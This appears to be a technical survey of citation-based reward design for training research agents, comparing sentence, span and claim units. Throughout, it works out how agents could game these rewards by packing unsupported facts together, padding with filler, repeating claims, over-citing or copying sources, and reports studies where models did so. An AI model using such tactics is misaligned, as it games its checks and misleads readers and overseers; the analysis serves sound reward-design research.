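1. The model learned to imitate cited answers from ChatGPT, because on its own it rarely cited anything.
2. It wrote new answers one sentence at a time. After each sentence, a program kept the eight partial answers with the highest rewards, and the best finished answer became a training example.
3. It trained with proximal policy optimisation, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. The program attached each reward to a particular place in the text: the end of a sentence for recall, the closing bracket of a citation for precision, and the end of the answer for the expected facts.

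Huang and colleagues also trained a version with a single combined reward for the whole answer. The table gives citation recall, citation precision and correctness as percentages.

| Model | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 74.7 / 71.0; 40.0 | 50.9 / 47.6; 13.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B after imitation | 74.8 / 68.0; 35.6 | 49.7 / 45.7; 12.0 |
| After all stages, one reward per answer | 74.9 / 69.4; 37.3 | 55.6 / 50.6; 11.2 |
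| After all stages, separate rewards | 77.8 / 76.3; 40.1 | 60.9 / 60.2; 11.5 |

Separate rewards worked better than a single reward on both datasets, though on QAMPARI, where answers are lists, citation scores rose by only about a point. This suggests that it helps to tell the model which sentence or citation failed, which GRPO does not do.

Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of the citation terms, using only the second training stage. When they removed both citation terms and kept the reward for expected facts, citation recall on ASQA fell from 77.7% to 49.5%, while correctness rose by about one point. With only the citation terms, recall was 79.4% and correctness was slightly lower than with the full reward.

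Citation scores may have improved partly because training and testing used the same formulas. The second stage also used the same entailment model as the test, although the third used a smaller one to save time. On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions not used in training, the share of supported sentences rose from 51% to 66%, but this was measured with a similar automatic metric. Huang and colleagues also read 30 test answers themselves and, judging by their percentages, found 19 citation errors: 12 misread or wrongly combined passages, 6 redundant citations, and 1 fact attributed to the wrong passage.

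### A reward for spans that the agent marks

Shao and colleagues' reward for open-ended reports comes mostly from a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer to the question, such as naming a particular study. One language model writes the criteria and another scores each report against them. Smaller rewards cover citations, the number of searches and the format.

The research agent DR Tulu wraps each cited span in a pair of tags that contain the IDs of one or more retrieved snippets. Its instructions are to wrap only the exact factual claim and leave filler text outside. Each wrapped span is a unit, and the text outside the tags forms uncited units. The judge's instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC*, which adapts this reward, suggest that these uncited units are sentences.

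For each cited unit, the judge reads all the cited snippets together and gives two verdicts:

recall = 1 if the snippets fully support the unit, 0.5 if they partly support it, otherwise 0

precision = 1 if the snippets are relevant to the unit, otherwise 0

An uncited unit has a precision of 1, because it contains no irrelevant citation. Its recall is 0 if the judge decides that it needs a source and 1 if it doesn't. The two values are then combined for each unit, and the results are averaged over the report:

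F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision), or 0 if both are 0

valid IDs = distinct cited IDs that match a retrieved snippet ÷ all distinct cited IDs, or 0 if there are none

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × valid IDs

There are six possible results for a unit:

| Unit | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, full support | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited, partial support | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
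| Cited, relevant but without enough support | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cited, irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncited, needs a source | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncited, needs no source | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the judge is consistent, recall alone determines a unit's F1. Snippets that support a claim even partly must also be relevant to it, so precision can be 0 only when recall is 0. F1 is therefore 1 for full support, 2/3 for partial support and 0 otherwise. The formula also can't detect a surplus citation, because the judge assesses the relevance of all the snippets together.

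In the ten-claim library report, six claims have citations, and the sources support five of them. Three uncited claims need a source, and the remark about atlases doesn't. If each claim is one unit, F1 is 1 for the five supported claims and the remark, and 0 for the other four, so the average is 0.6. If all the IDs are real, the citation reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76. If each citation has a different ID and the agent invented one of the six, the reward falls to 0.69.

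The remark about atlases raises the average here, whereas the citation metrics with a filter exclude such text. A report whose IDs are all valid would also get 0.4 even if every unit failed. But if every report in a group has only valid IDs, that 0.4 cancels out and only the F1 values affect the advantages.

#### The cost of judging during training

Each training step used 32 questions with eight reports each, or 256 reports. The finished agent's answers to AstaBench questions averaged about 36 citations. If each citation had its own tags, the two verdicts for every cited unit would require more than 18,000 judge calls per step, plus any calls for uncited text.

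Computing the reward from tags avoids the extra calls and mistakes of a separate claim extractor, but it also lets the agent decide where each unit begins and ends.

A small model can also serve as the judge. Shao and colleagues trained another version of DR Tulu in which Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu was built from, served as the judge and wrote the rubrics. After 1,000 steps, this version scored 85.3 on AstaBench, compared with 85.8 for the version that used GPT-4.1 models.

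### What *DEEPRUBRIC* changes

*DEEPRUBRIC* keeps the F1 for each unit but replaces the share of valid IDs with a score that has four parts:

- v, the share of distinct cited IDs that are valid
- m, the share of cited spans that are long enough to be meaningful
- d, a score from 0 to 1 for how widely and evenly the citations are spread through the report
- n, the number of distinct valid IDs divided by six, up to a maximum of 1

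format score = v × m × (0.7 + 0.1 × d + 0.2 × n)

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × format score

An agent gets extra credit for each distinct snippet it cites, up to six. The spread score depends partly on whether the citations cover enough of the report and whether their average position is near the middle.

The length rule can lower the reward for citing short claims separately. A cited span counts as meaningful only if it has at least four words or similar units and at least 18 characters. In the library sentence, "opened in 1932" has 14 characters and "holds 40,000 maps" has 17, so both are too short. If this sentence were the whole report and the agent marked the two facts separately, the format score would be 0 and the citation reward 0.6, even with full support for both facts. If the agent instead put one pair of tags around the whole sentence and cited both pages, the reward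 would be between 0.91 and 0.95, depending on the spread score. DR Tulu's formula gives 1 in both cases.

The judge's instructions follow *LongCite*'s loose definitions of support, in which partial support means that more than half of the statement is supported. In the partial case, page [1] supports exactly half of the library sentence. If the sentence is graded as a single unit, the judge could reasonably call this partial support (an F1 of 0.67) or no support (an F1 of 0).

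The citation reward makes up a fifth of the total:

total reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × output format + 0.2 × citation reward + 0.1 × searches

The F1 values can therefore contribute at most 0.12 to the total, and the credit for distinct sources at most 0.016. These small weights can still have a large influence on training. If all eight reports on a question score the same on everything else, the advantages depend entirely on the citation reward, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even small differences. For example, two reports might differ only because one has a sixth source, which adds less than 0.003 to the total.

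### What happened when the reward was switched off

In DR Tulu's main training run, Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward after 650 of the 4,000 steps. They found that the reward had levelled off and no longer improved performance, while the many judge calls greatly slowed training. They switched it back on from step 3,350 to the end because citation performance had dropped. The reward was active for about a third of the run.

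To test its effect, they continued training from step 650 in two ways that differed only in whether the citation reward was on. At step 1,300, the two versions had these scores:

| Benchmark | With citation reward | Without |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA (academic questions) | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| AstaBench (questions about scientific literature) | 86.4 | 86.7 |
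| *DeepResearch Bench* | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that the rubric, not the citation reward, produced most of the gains. That is reasonable for the overall quality of the reports, but the comparison is a weak test of citation quality. Of these four scores, only the AstaBench score includes citation precision and recall. They make up half of that score and so an eighth of the overall average. A large drop in citation quality would probably have lowered the AstaBench score, but better content could have hidden a small one.

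Both versions had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the test shows only that removing it for the next 650 steps does little harm to an agent's average score. How an agent would cite if it had never received the reward remains untested, and the later drop in the main run suggests that citation quality may decline over time.

Citation scores on AstaBench give a rough picture of the longer run. *DEEPRUBRIC* reports the scores for steps 1,000 and 1,900, and Shao and colleagues report those for the start and end of DR Tulu's training.

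| Agent | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu before reinforcement learning | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| DR Tulu, step 1,000 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| DR Tulu, step 1,900 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| DR Tulu, final version | 90.5 | 71.6 |
| *DEEPRUBRIC* agent before reinforcement learning | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| *DEEPRUBRIC* agent, step 140 | 91.5 | 72.2 |

Precision and recall both fell slightly between steps 1,000 and 1,900, when the reward was off. By the end, precision had recovered but recall had not. Changes of two points may be noise, since the two papers' overall AstaBench scores for step 1,000 differ by about a point.

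The gains since the start of training are much larger, even though both agents' citation rewards used marked spans and AstaBench checks whole sentences with a different judge. The citation rewards may not account for all of these gains, because the rubric and other rewards were also active. The table can't show which of the two citation rewards is better, because the agents also differ in their training questions, rubrics and judges, and all the ablations in *DEEPRUBRIC* keep the same mix of rewards.

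None of these runs tests whether marked spans are a better unit than sentences or extracted claims. To test this, researchers would have to do several runs with the same starting model, judge and other rewards, and change only the unit.

A sample report from DR Tulu suggests that marked spans may make the writing repetitive. Asked about a variant of a gene called CACNA1A, the agent often makes a point in ordinary text and then nearly repeats it in one or more marked spans, using words close to the source. For example, one sentence explains that the gene is involved in three disorders, and the marked span after it lists the same three. The marked text is easy to support, but the reader gets the information twice, and the first version has no citation of its own. One example can't show that the reward caused this. Shao and colleagues anticipated a related problem, in which an agent copies retrieved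 text word for word to raise its citation precision. Their rubrics change during training, so the model that writes them can add a criterion that penalises copying.

### A reward for claims taken from the question

The unit can also come from the question instead of the answer. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train agents that search many web pages for a short answer. The reward for such agents usually depends only on whether the answer is right, so an agent can earn it by guessing or by checking only some of the conditions in the question.

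Before training, a language model splits each question into single factual statements and marks the names that the agent has to find. Suppose the question is, "Who designed the map library that opened in 1932, holds 40,000 maps and stands in the town where the first national atlas was printed?" The hidden names are the designer, the library and the town, and there are five statements:

- The designer designed the library.
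- The library opened in 1932.
- The library holds 40,000 maps.
- The library stands in the town.
- The first national atlas was printed in the town.

A statement earns credit if it passes three checks. First, the agent's final response must give all the hidden names in the statement. Second, the cited pages must fully support the statement once those names are filled in. The judge pools everything the agent saw on up to 20 cited pages, a limit that stops the agent from raising its score by citing a huge number of them. Third, the statement must connect to the agent's answer through other supported statements that share a name. For example, naming a town that fits the clue about the atlas earns nothing if no supported statement links the town to the library.

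statement reward = statements that pass all three checks ÷ all statements in the question

If the answer is wrong, the total reward is 0. If it is right:

total reward = 0.7 + 0.3 × (statement reward ÷ highest statement reward in the group)

Suppose the agent correctly names the designer and the library but not the town, so the first three statements pass the first check. If the cited pages support the designer and the opening date but not the number of maps, two of the five statements pass all the checks, and the statement reward is 0.4. If the best response in the group has a statement reward of 0.8, the total reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × (0.4 / 0.8) = 0.85.

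This method doesn't need to extract claims from the answer or map them, because the statements are fixed in advance and the judge reads all the cited pages together. It resembles citation recall, but the denominator is the number of statements the question requires, not the number the agent wrote. Unsupported remarks unrelated to the five statements don't lower the reward, and neither do extra citations within the limit of 20.

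Zhang and colleagues compared this reward with one for correct answers only. They counted the cited pages and the statements that passed each check on difficult questions that all versions of a 30-billion-parameter agent had solved. The questions had an average of 10.1 statements each.

| Training | Cited pages | Names given | Also supported | Also connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
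| Reward for correct answers only | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Reward for correct answers and statements | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Rewarding only correct answers left the agent with fewer supported statements than before, even on questions it answered correctly, while the statement reward increased the number. This is more direct evidence than DR Tulu's test that a citation reward can change how an agent uses sources, though the table counts the same thing that the reward measures. Accuracy also improved. On the full set of questions, taken from BrowseComp, the agent answered 24.8% correctly with the statement reward and 18.9% without it when it had room for long searches.

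When Zhang and colleagues removed the connection check from the reward, a smaller agent's accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 15.1%, because it learned to find names that fitted single statements but were unrelated to the answer. When they also gave the statement reward to wrong answers, accuracy fell to 13.3%. In a group with few correct answers, a wrong but well-cited response could then have a positive advantage, so training would reinforce it.

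The judge was fairly reliable, matching a human reviewer on 95% of 164 statements. But the method depends on questions that spell out their conditions, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not transfer directly to open-ended ones. A request for a report on the history of map libraries, for example, doesn't contain the facts that the report should establish. The trained 30-billion-parameter agent still scored higher for its reports on *DeepResearch Bench*, with 42.0 compared with 39.3 for the version trained only on correct answers. Those scores cover comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, so they don't show whether the citations were any better.

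## What does each unit reward an agent for writing?

The reward formulas show which ways of writing raise a score, even where nobody has tested how agents respond. Unless a source is named, the calculations in this section are derived from those formulas, not from observing trained agents. They compare ways of presenting the same facts and sources, and assume the judge makes no mistakes. These scoring differences can affect an agent even if it never works out the arithmetic. If one of eight sampled reports happens to arrange its facts in a way that scores better, GRPO makes that arrangement more likely.

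### Packing facts into sentences

Suppose an agent has ten facts for its report on the map library and cites a page for each, but the pages support only five. The table gives the score for four arrangements. For DR Tulu's formula, each sentence is one marked span, and the score is the average F1.

| Arrangement | Sentences, all or nothing | Sentences, half credit for any support | Marked spans, DR Tulu | Independently extracted claims |
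|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sentences with one fact each | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Five sentences, each with one supported and one unsupported fact | 0% | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Five sentences with one supported fact each, and one with all five unsupported facts | 83% | 83% | 83% | 50% |
| Four sentences with one supported fact each, and one with the other six facts | 80% | 90% | 93% | 50% |

All-or-nothing scoring rewards an agent for putting all its unsupported facts in one sentence, because a sentence can fail only once. If the judge gives half credit for any support at all, the agent also gains by adding one supported fact to that sentence. A judge that requires support for more than half of the sentence would give it no credit.

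The same rule discourages combining supported facts. If the agent puts its five supported facts in one sentence and its five unsupported facts in separate sentences, sentence recall is 1/6, or 17%. The agent therefore scores best by giving each supported fact its own short sentence and packing the unsupported facts into a few long ones. Short sentences are easy to check but choppy to read. *Thomson* (2026), which describes training a model to write research reports among other tasks, includes a separate style reward for flowing prose.

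An independent claim extractor removes the incentive to pack, since it finds ten claims however the facts are arranged. *Thomson* extracts the claims from each report once and uses them for every reward that needs them. But extractors sometimes leave facts joined, as GPT-5-mini did in tests by Han and colleagues. If an extractor returned the five unsupported facts as one claim, the score would be 83% again. Training against a single extractor could therefore reward phrasing that it fails to split. Developers could check for this by scoring some reports with a second extractor.

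### Where a marked span ends

DR Tulu's reward lets the agent decide where each cited unit begins and ends. Suppose the agent writes one supported fact and one unsupported fact. If it marks them separately, their F1 scores are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. If it marks them as one span and the judge finds partial support, the span gets 0.67. The combined span scores higher because F1 is the harmonic mean of its recall, 0.5, and its precision, 1. With recall alone, both versions would get 0.5.

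With three supported facts and one unsupported fact, four separate spans average 0.75 and one joint span gets 0.67. The agent can average 0.89 by marking two of the supported facts separately and joining the third to the unsupported one.

In a longer report, joining facts also reduces the number of units in the average. Joining one supported and one unsupported fact raises the report's average if the other spans average more than about 0.33. Joining all four facts in the second example raises it if the other spans average more than about 0.78. For example, if a report has 100 other spans that average 0.9, its overall average is 0.894 with the four facts separate and 0.898 with them joined. An agent that cites well therefore gains more from hiding an error in a larger span than an agent that cites badly does.

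The incentive is stronger if the judge counts a statement as fully supported when most of it is supported, as in *DEEPRUBRIC*. A span that joins four facts, three of them supported, could then get an F1 of 1, while separate spans for the same facts would average 0.75.

An independent extractor would help here too, by splitting each span into claims before the judge evaluates it, but it would require more compute and introduce its own errors.

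### Padding with text that needs no source

Under DR Tulu's formula, an uncited sentence that needs no source gets the maximum score of 1. Suppose a report has four claims with an average F1 of 0.5. If the agent adds four sentences such as "The next section describes the collection", the average becomes (4 × 0.5 + 4 × 1) / 8 = 0.75.

This increase adds 0.15 to the citation reward, or about 0.03 to the total reward in *DEEPRUBRIC*. Its content judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4. If a question has ten criteria of equal weight, one extra point on one criterion adds 0.0125 to the total. Four empty sentences can therefore add more to the total than two content points, unless they lower another part of the reward.

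Leaving such sentences out of the average keeps the score at 0.5. Hirsch and colleagues use a filter that does this for evaluation, and a reward could do the same. Under ALCE's rule, every uncited sentence fails, so if two of the four claims pass, adding the four sentences lowers sentence recall from 50% to 25%. This discourages both padding and useful transitions.

*Thomson* addresses padding with a separate reward. A judge reads each sentence in the context of the whole report and labels it "material", "supporting" or "non-essential". A sentence is material if removing it would change the advice. Each label has a weight, and the reward is the average weight over all sentences. A sentence that only announces the next section should lower this average. But the unit is again the sentence, so an agent could avoid the penalty by attaching filler to a material sentence.

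### Splitting and repeating supported claims

An agent can't easily raise claim recall by packing, but it can by adding easy claims. In the report with ten facts, suppose the agent states the library's opening date ten more times in different words. If the extractor counts every version, 15 of 20 claims are supported, and recall rises from 50% to 75%.

Splitting claims has a similar effect. "The library holds 40,000 maps" is one unsupported claim if no page gives the number. But if the text leads the extractor to list "the library holds maps" as a separate claim, any page that mentions the maps supports it. Splitting all five unsupported facts this way would give 10 supported claims out of 15, or 67%, although the report contains no more information.

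Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tested whether models can exploit this weakness in factual precision, the share of claims that outside evidence supports. They tuned models to write repetitive or obvious biographies, which could score more than 80% with almost no substantial information. In one of their examples, repeating ten times that Joe Biden is a human earns a perfect score.

Their remedy selects claims after extraction and before verification. It keeps the set of claims with the most total information in which no claim follows from another. A model estimates how surprising each claim is to someone who already knows a few trivial facts, such as that the person exists. "The library holds maps" follows from "The library holds 40,000 maps", so only one can count, normally the more informative one. The selection also has to limit claims that don't follow from the original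 text, since splitters sometimes invent them.

This filter may bring back some packing of several facts into one claim. Jiang and colleagues note that it can select a joint claim over its parts when the joint claim is surprising enough. A report could then lose credit for several supported facts because one detail in the joint claim is wrong.

Repetition seems to matter less when no reward encourages it. *DnDScore* (2024) applied the same filter to claims from machine-written biographies. Removing duplicates changed the factual score by no more than two percent for most extraction methods, and by almost four percent for one. A developer could therefore find little repetition in an evaluation and still need to remove duplicates once the score becomes a reward.

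*EG-GRPO* (2026) trains agents with a reward that counts each fact only once. Each question comes with a list of the facts needed to answer it, all weighted equally. A judge finds the earliest retrieved text that supports each fact, and the agent gets credit only for the step that first retrieved that text. This reward is for searching, but a citation reward could likewise count each supported fact only the first time it appears in a report.

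#### Content rewards and length control

Removing duplicates doesn't stop an agent from adding new claims that are true but irrelevant. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model trained on long answers with a reward for factual precision alone gained 24.7 percentage points in precision, but its answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. Some of the added facts were less relevant to the question. With a second reward for relevance, precision still rose by 23.1 points, and the win rate was 54.4%.

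When the same study gave more weight to the amount of detail, the model wrote 88% more factual claims than the original model. Its precision was still 22 points higher, but its win rate fell to 45.7% even with the relevance reward. A content reward therefore helps only while it is strong enough to offset the reward gained from extra claims.

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang and colleagues raised the statement reward's share of the total reward from 0 to 0.5, and the agent's overall performance peaked at 0.3. This suggests that citation rewards can be too strong as well as too weak, although the best weight may be different for a long report.

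A length penalty lowers the reward for repetition and filler. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines one with a general quality reward and a factuality reward based on a checklist of facts prepared in advance for each question. Unlike citation recall, a checklist rewards the agent for covering the subject. If an agent's reward consisted only of citation recall and a length penalty, one short, well-supported sentence would score higher than a full report with a few errors.

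DR Tulu's training had an upper limit on output length. Shao and colleagues found that output length fell at first, then slowly rose, and fell again after thousands of steps. They suggest that the later decline came from the limits on output and tool calls. However, total length does not show whether the share of padding changed.

### Citing more sources than necessary

DR Tulu's judge assesses all the cited snippets together, so an extra irrelevant source usually doesn't lower the score. If snippet [1] fully supports the library's opening date and the agent also cites [2], which is about a different library, the F1 is still 1.

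The extra source can even raise the agent's reward. If an agent cites six different IDs and one is invented, the share of valid IDs is 5/6. Adding four real but useless IDs to claims that already have support raises the share to 9/10 and the citation reward by about 0.03. The score for distinct sources in *DEEPRUBRIC* creates a similar incentive, but only up to six sources.

The incentive is stronger when the agent doesn't know which source supports a claim. Suppose it has five snippets on the right topic, and each has an independent 30% chance of fully supporting the claim. Citing one gives an expected F1 of 0.3. Citing all five raises it to 0.83, the chance that at least one supports the claim (1 − 0.7⁵), but leaves the reader with five snippets to search.

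Attaching a doubtful source to an unsupported claim also can't lower an agent's score. An uncited claim that needs a source gets an F1 of 0, the same as a claim with an irrelevant citation. If the judge wrongly accepts 14% of unsupported citations, as GPT-5.4-mini did in Leung and colleagues' test, adding a citation raises the expected F1 from 0 to at least 0.14.

Penalising each bad citation instead gives the agent a reason to verify a claim before writing it, or to drop it. Huang and colleagues used a reward of 0.2 or −0.2 for each sentence and citation. Under that reward, citing one of the same five snippets has an expected value of −0.16, citing all five has an expected value of −0.27, and leaving the claim out gives 0. But this reward needs a precision test that doesn't penalise useful second sources, and each extra judgment adds to the cost.

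A fixed limit on citations takes less work to apply. In the example with five snippets, ALCE's limit of three citations per sentence would reduce the best expected F1 from 0.83 to 0.66, but the agent would still gain from citing three sources when it needs only one.

*Proof-of-Use* (2025) tests whether the agent depends on the evidence it cites. At a step where the agent has judged the evidence useful, the method replaces the cited text with snippets on an unrelated topic and measures how much the agent's confidence in that judgment changes. The reward favours agents whose judgment responds to the replacement, so an agent that cites text without using it should do badly. However, the method replaces all the cited text at once, so it could miss an unused citation that appears alongside a useful one.

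### Copying the source

A statement is easiest to support when it repeats its source word for word. Gao and colleagues' copying experiment showed how high this can push citation scores. *DEEPRUBRIC* may add to the incentive to copy, because its instructions to the judge describe fully supported text as almost identical to the snippet. Under a strict reading, a copied sentence would get an F1 of 1 and a good paraphrase only 0.67.

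Copying raises the score under either unit, but copying a dense sentence raises it more when citations are checked by claim. Suppose the agent adds a copied sentence with five facts to the original report of ten one-fact sentences, half of them supported. Sentence recall rises from 5/10 to 6/11, or 55%. Claim recall rises from 5/10 to 10/15, or 67%, because all five copied facts count.

Shao and colleagues' changing rubrics are a possible remedy. At each training step, a model reads all eight reports on a question and writes new criteria. *Positive rubrics* describe strengths or new knowledge in the reports, and *negative rubrics* describe faults that should lower the score, such as verbatim copying.

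The DR Tulu paper demonstrates the method on a fault other than copying. A model trained on a single request for a survey paper included irrelevant Python code in some of its answers. The method produced negative rubrics that penalised the code, and fewer answers contained it than in a run with a fixed rubric. The paper does not report how often DR Tulu copied its sources or how much the rubrics reduced copying.

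The method also depends on differences between reports. After each step, a program discards the newer criteria on which every report gets the same score, since they can't affect GRPO's advantages. If all eight reports copied their sources, a rule against copying would be discarded. A fixed measure, such as the longest run of words that a report shares with its sources, would still show the copying. But it too would only work as a reward if at least one report copied less than the others.

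### When every report gets the same score

GRPO learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every report in a group, because all the advantages are 0. All-or-nothing verdicts make identical rewards more likely, especially when a report contains few units.

Suppose an agent answers with one sentence that contains five facts, and each fact independently has a 30% chance of being supported. The sentence passes only if all five facts are supported, which happens about 0.2% of the time, so all eight answers in a group fail about 98% of the time. They then get the same reward, even if some have four supported facts and others have none. With claim recall, the chance that all eight answers get the same score is below 0.1%.

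Two 40-sentence reports rarely tie, because each score averages 40 verdicts. Ties become common again if the whole report gets a single verdict that requires every sentence to pass. Even if each sentence independently has a 90% chance of passing, only about 1.5% of reports would pass, and in 89% of groups of eight, all the reports would fail.

Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) call this loss of signal *advantage collapse* in *SEVA*. Their agent checks whether a source supports a claim, but does not write reports. Its output includes the matching text, reasoning steps, a verdict and a diagnosis of any error. One version received a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. Another received separate credit for different parts of its output.

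After 350 training steps, the version with separate credit had raised its F1 from 64.9 to 69.0. The version with the yes-or-no reward remained below 65 and still produced badly formatted output 28% of the time. This is fairly direct evidence that partial credit can help when a task has several parts.

Yuan and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their result. They report advantages of only about ±0.04 for a group in which two of eight responses earn the reward, but their formula divides by the standard deviation, which gives about 1.7 for those two responses and −0.6 for the others. Advantages are exactly zero only if all eight rewards are the same. The average yes-or-no reward was about 0.4, so this would happen in only about 2% of groups if every response had the same chance of earning the reward. It would happen more often if some questions were much harder than others, but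 the collapse of advantages to zero may not be enough to explain why training stalled.

Separate credit also raised the share of supported claims that the trained verifier wrongly rejected, from 31.8% to 35.9%. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the reward for error diagnoses, which gave the model more ways to earn credit when it rejected a claim.

Partial credit can also make an agent less likely to succeed fully. *TRACE* (2026) trains agents to identify the causes of changes in data, rather than to cite sources. Before reinforcement learning, the agent identified all the causes in 63.7% of test cases. Training with a graded reward lowered this to 59.6%, while adding a bonus for complete answers raised it to 75.7%. Some advantage is expected, because the bonus rewards exactly what the test measures. A citation reward could still combine the two, using claim recall to distinguish between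 partly supported sentences and adding a bonus for fully supported ones.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) similarly adds the average factuality of the reasoning steps to a reward for the correct answer, so that wrong answers also provide some information. Claim recall could serve the same purpose for a research agent.

### The closest comparison from training

No published experiment appears to have trained the same research agent with sentences as the citation unit in one run and claims in another, with everything else equal. The closest comparison is in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, where Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained the same models with two main rewards for factual accuracy. The first was the share of extracted claims that retrieved documents support. The second was 1 if a judge found no contradiction between the whole answer and the documents, and 0 otherwise.

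The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a model judge prefers the answers, so higher is better.

| Reward | Incorrect claims in long answers | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Whole answer without contradictions | 37.5% | 53.9 | 17.9 |

Both rewards greatly reduced errors, but the claim reward made the answers less useful. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained on it wrote irrelevant facts and trivially true generalities. The calculations predict this padding for claim recall without a content reward or a filter.

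With the whole-answer reward, the model left out uncertain facts. Its biographies fell from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. But the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers when Chen and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving away from the original model.

The two rewards differ in more than the unit, because one requires support and the other requires only that the documents don't contradict the answer. Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of claims that the documents did not contradict. The model again wrote true but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell, so the difference between requiring support and requiring no contradiction can't explain the whole problem. Scoring the whole answer from 0 to 10 also failed, because the model learned the style that the judge scored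 highly. Judging the answer as a whole was therefore not enough, and much of the benefit seems to come from the all-or-nothing verdict.

The result may not carry over to research reports. An unsupported fact passes the whole-answer test if no document contradicts it, but fails a citation check. Long reports would therefore fail an all-or-nothing citation check much more often, and many groups would have no passing report to learn from.

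A direct test could use the design of *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which starts every run from the same model with the same settings and changes only the reward. One run uses a score for the whole caption, and others use claim precision, claim recall or both. A similar experiment on citations should grade every agent both by sentence and by claim, since each agent is likely to do best on the metric it trained on. Counting facts per sentence, filler sentences and sources per claim would also show whether the agents had learned to pack sentences with facts, pad their reports or over-cite.
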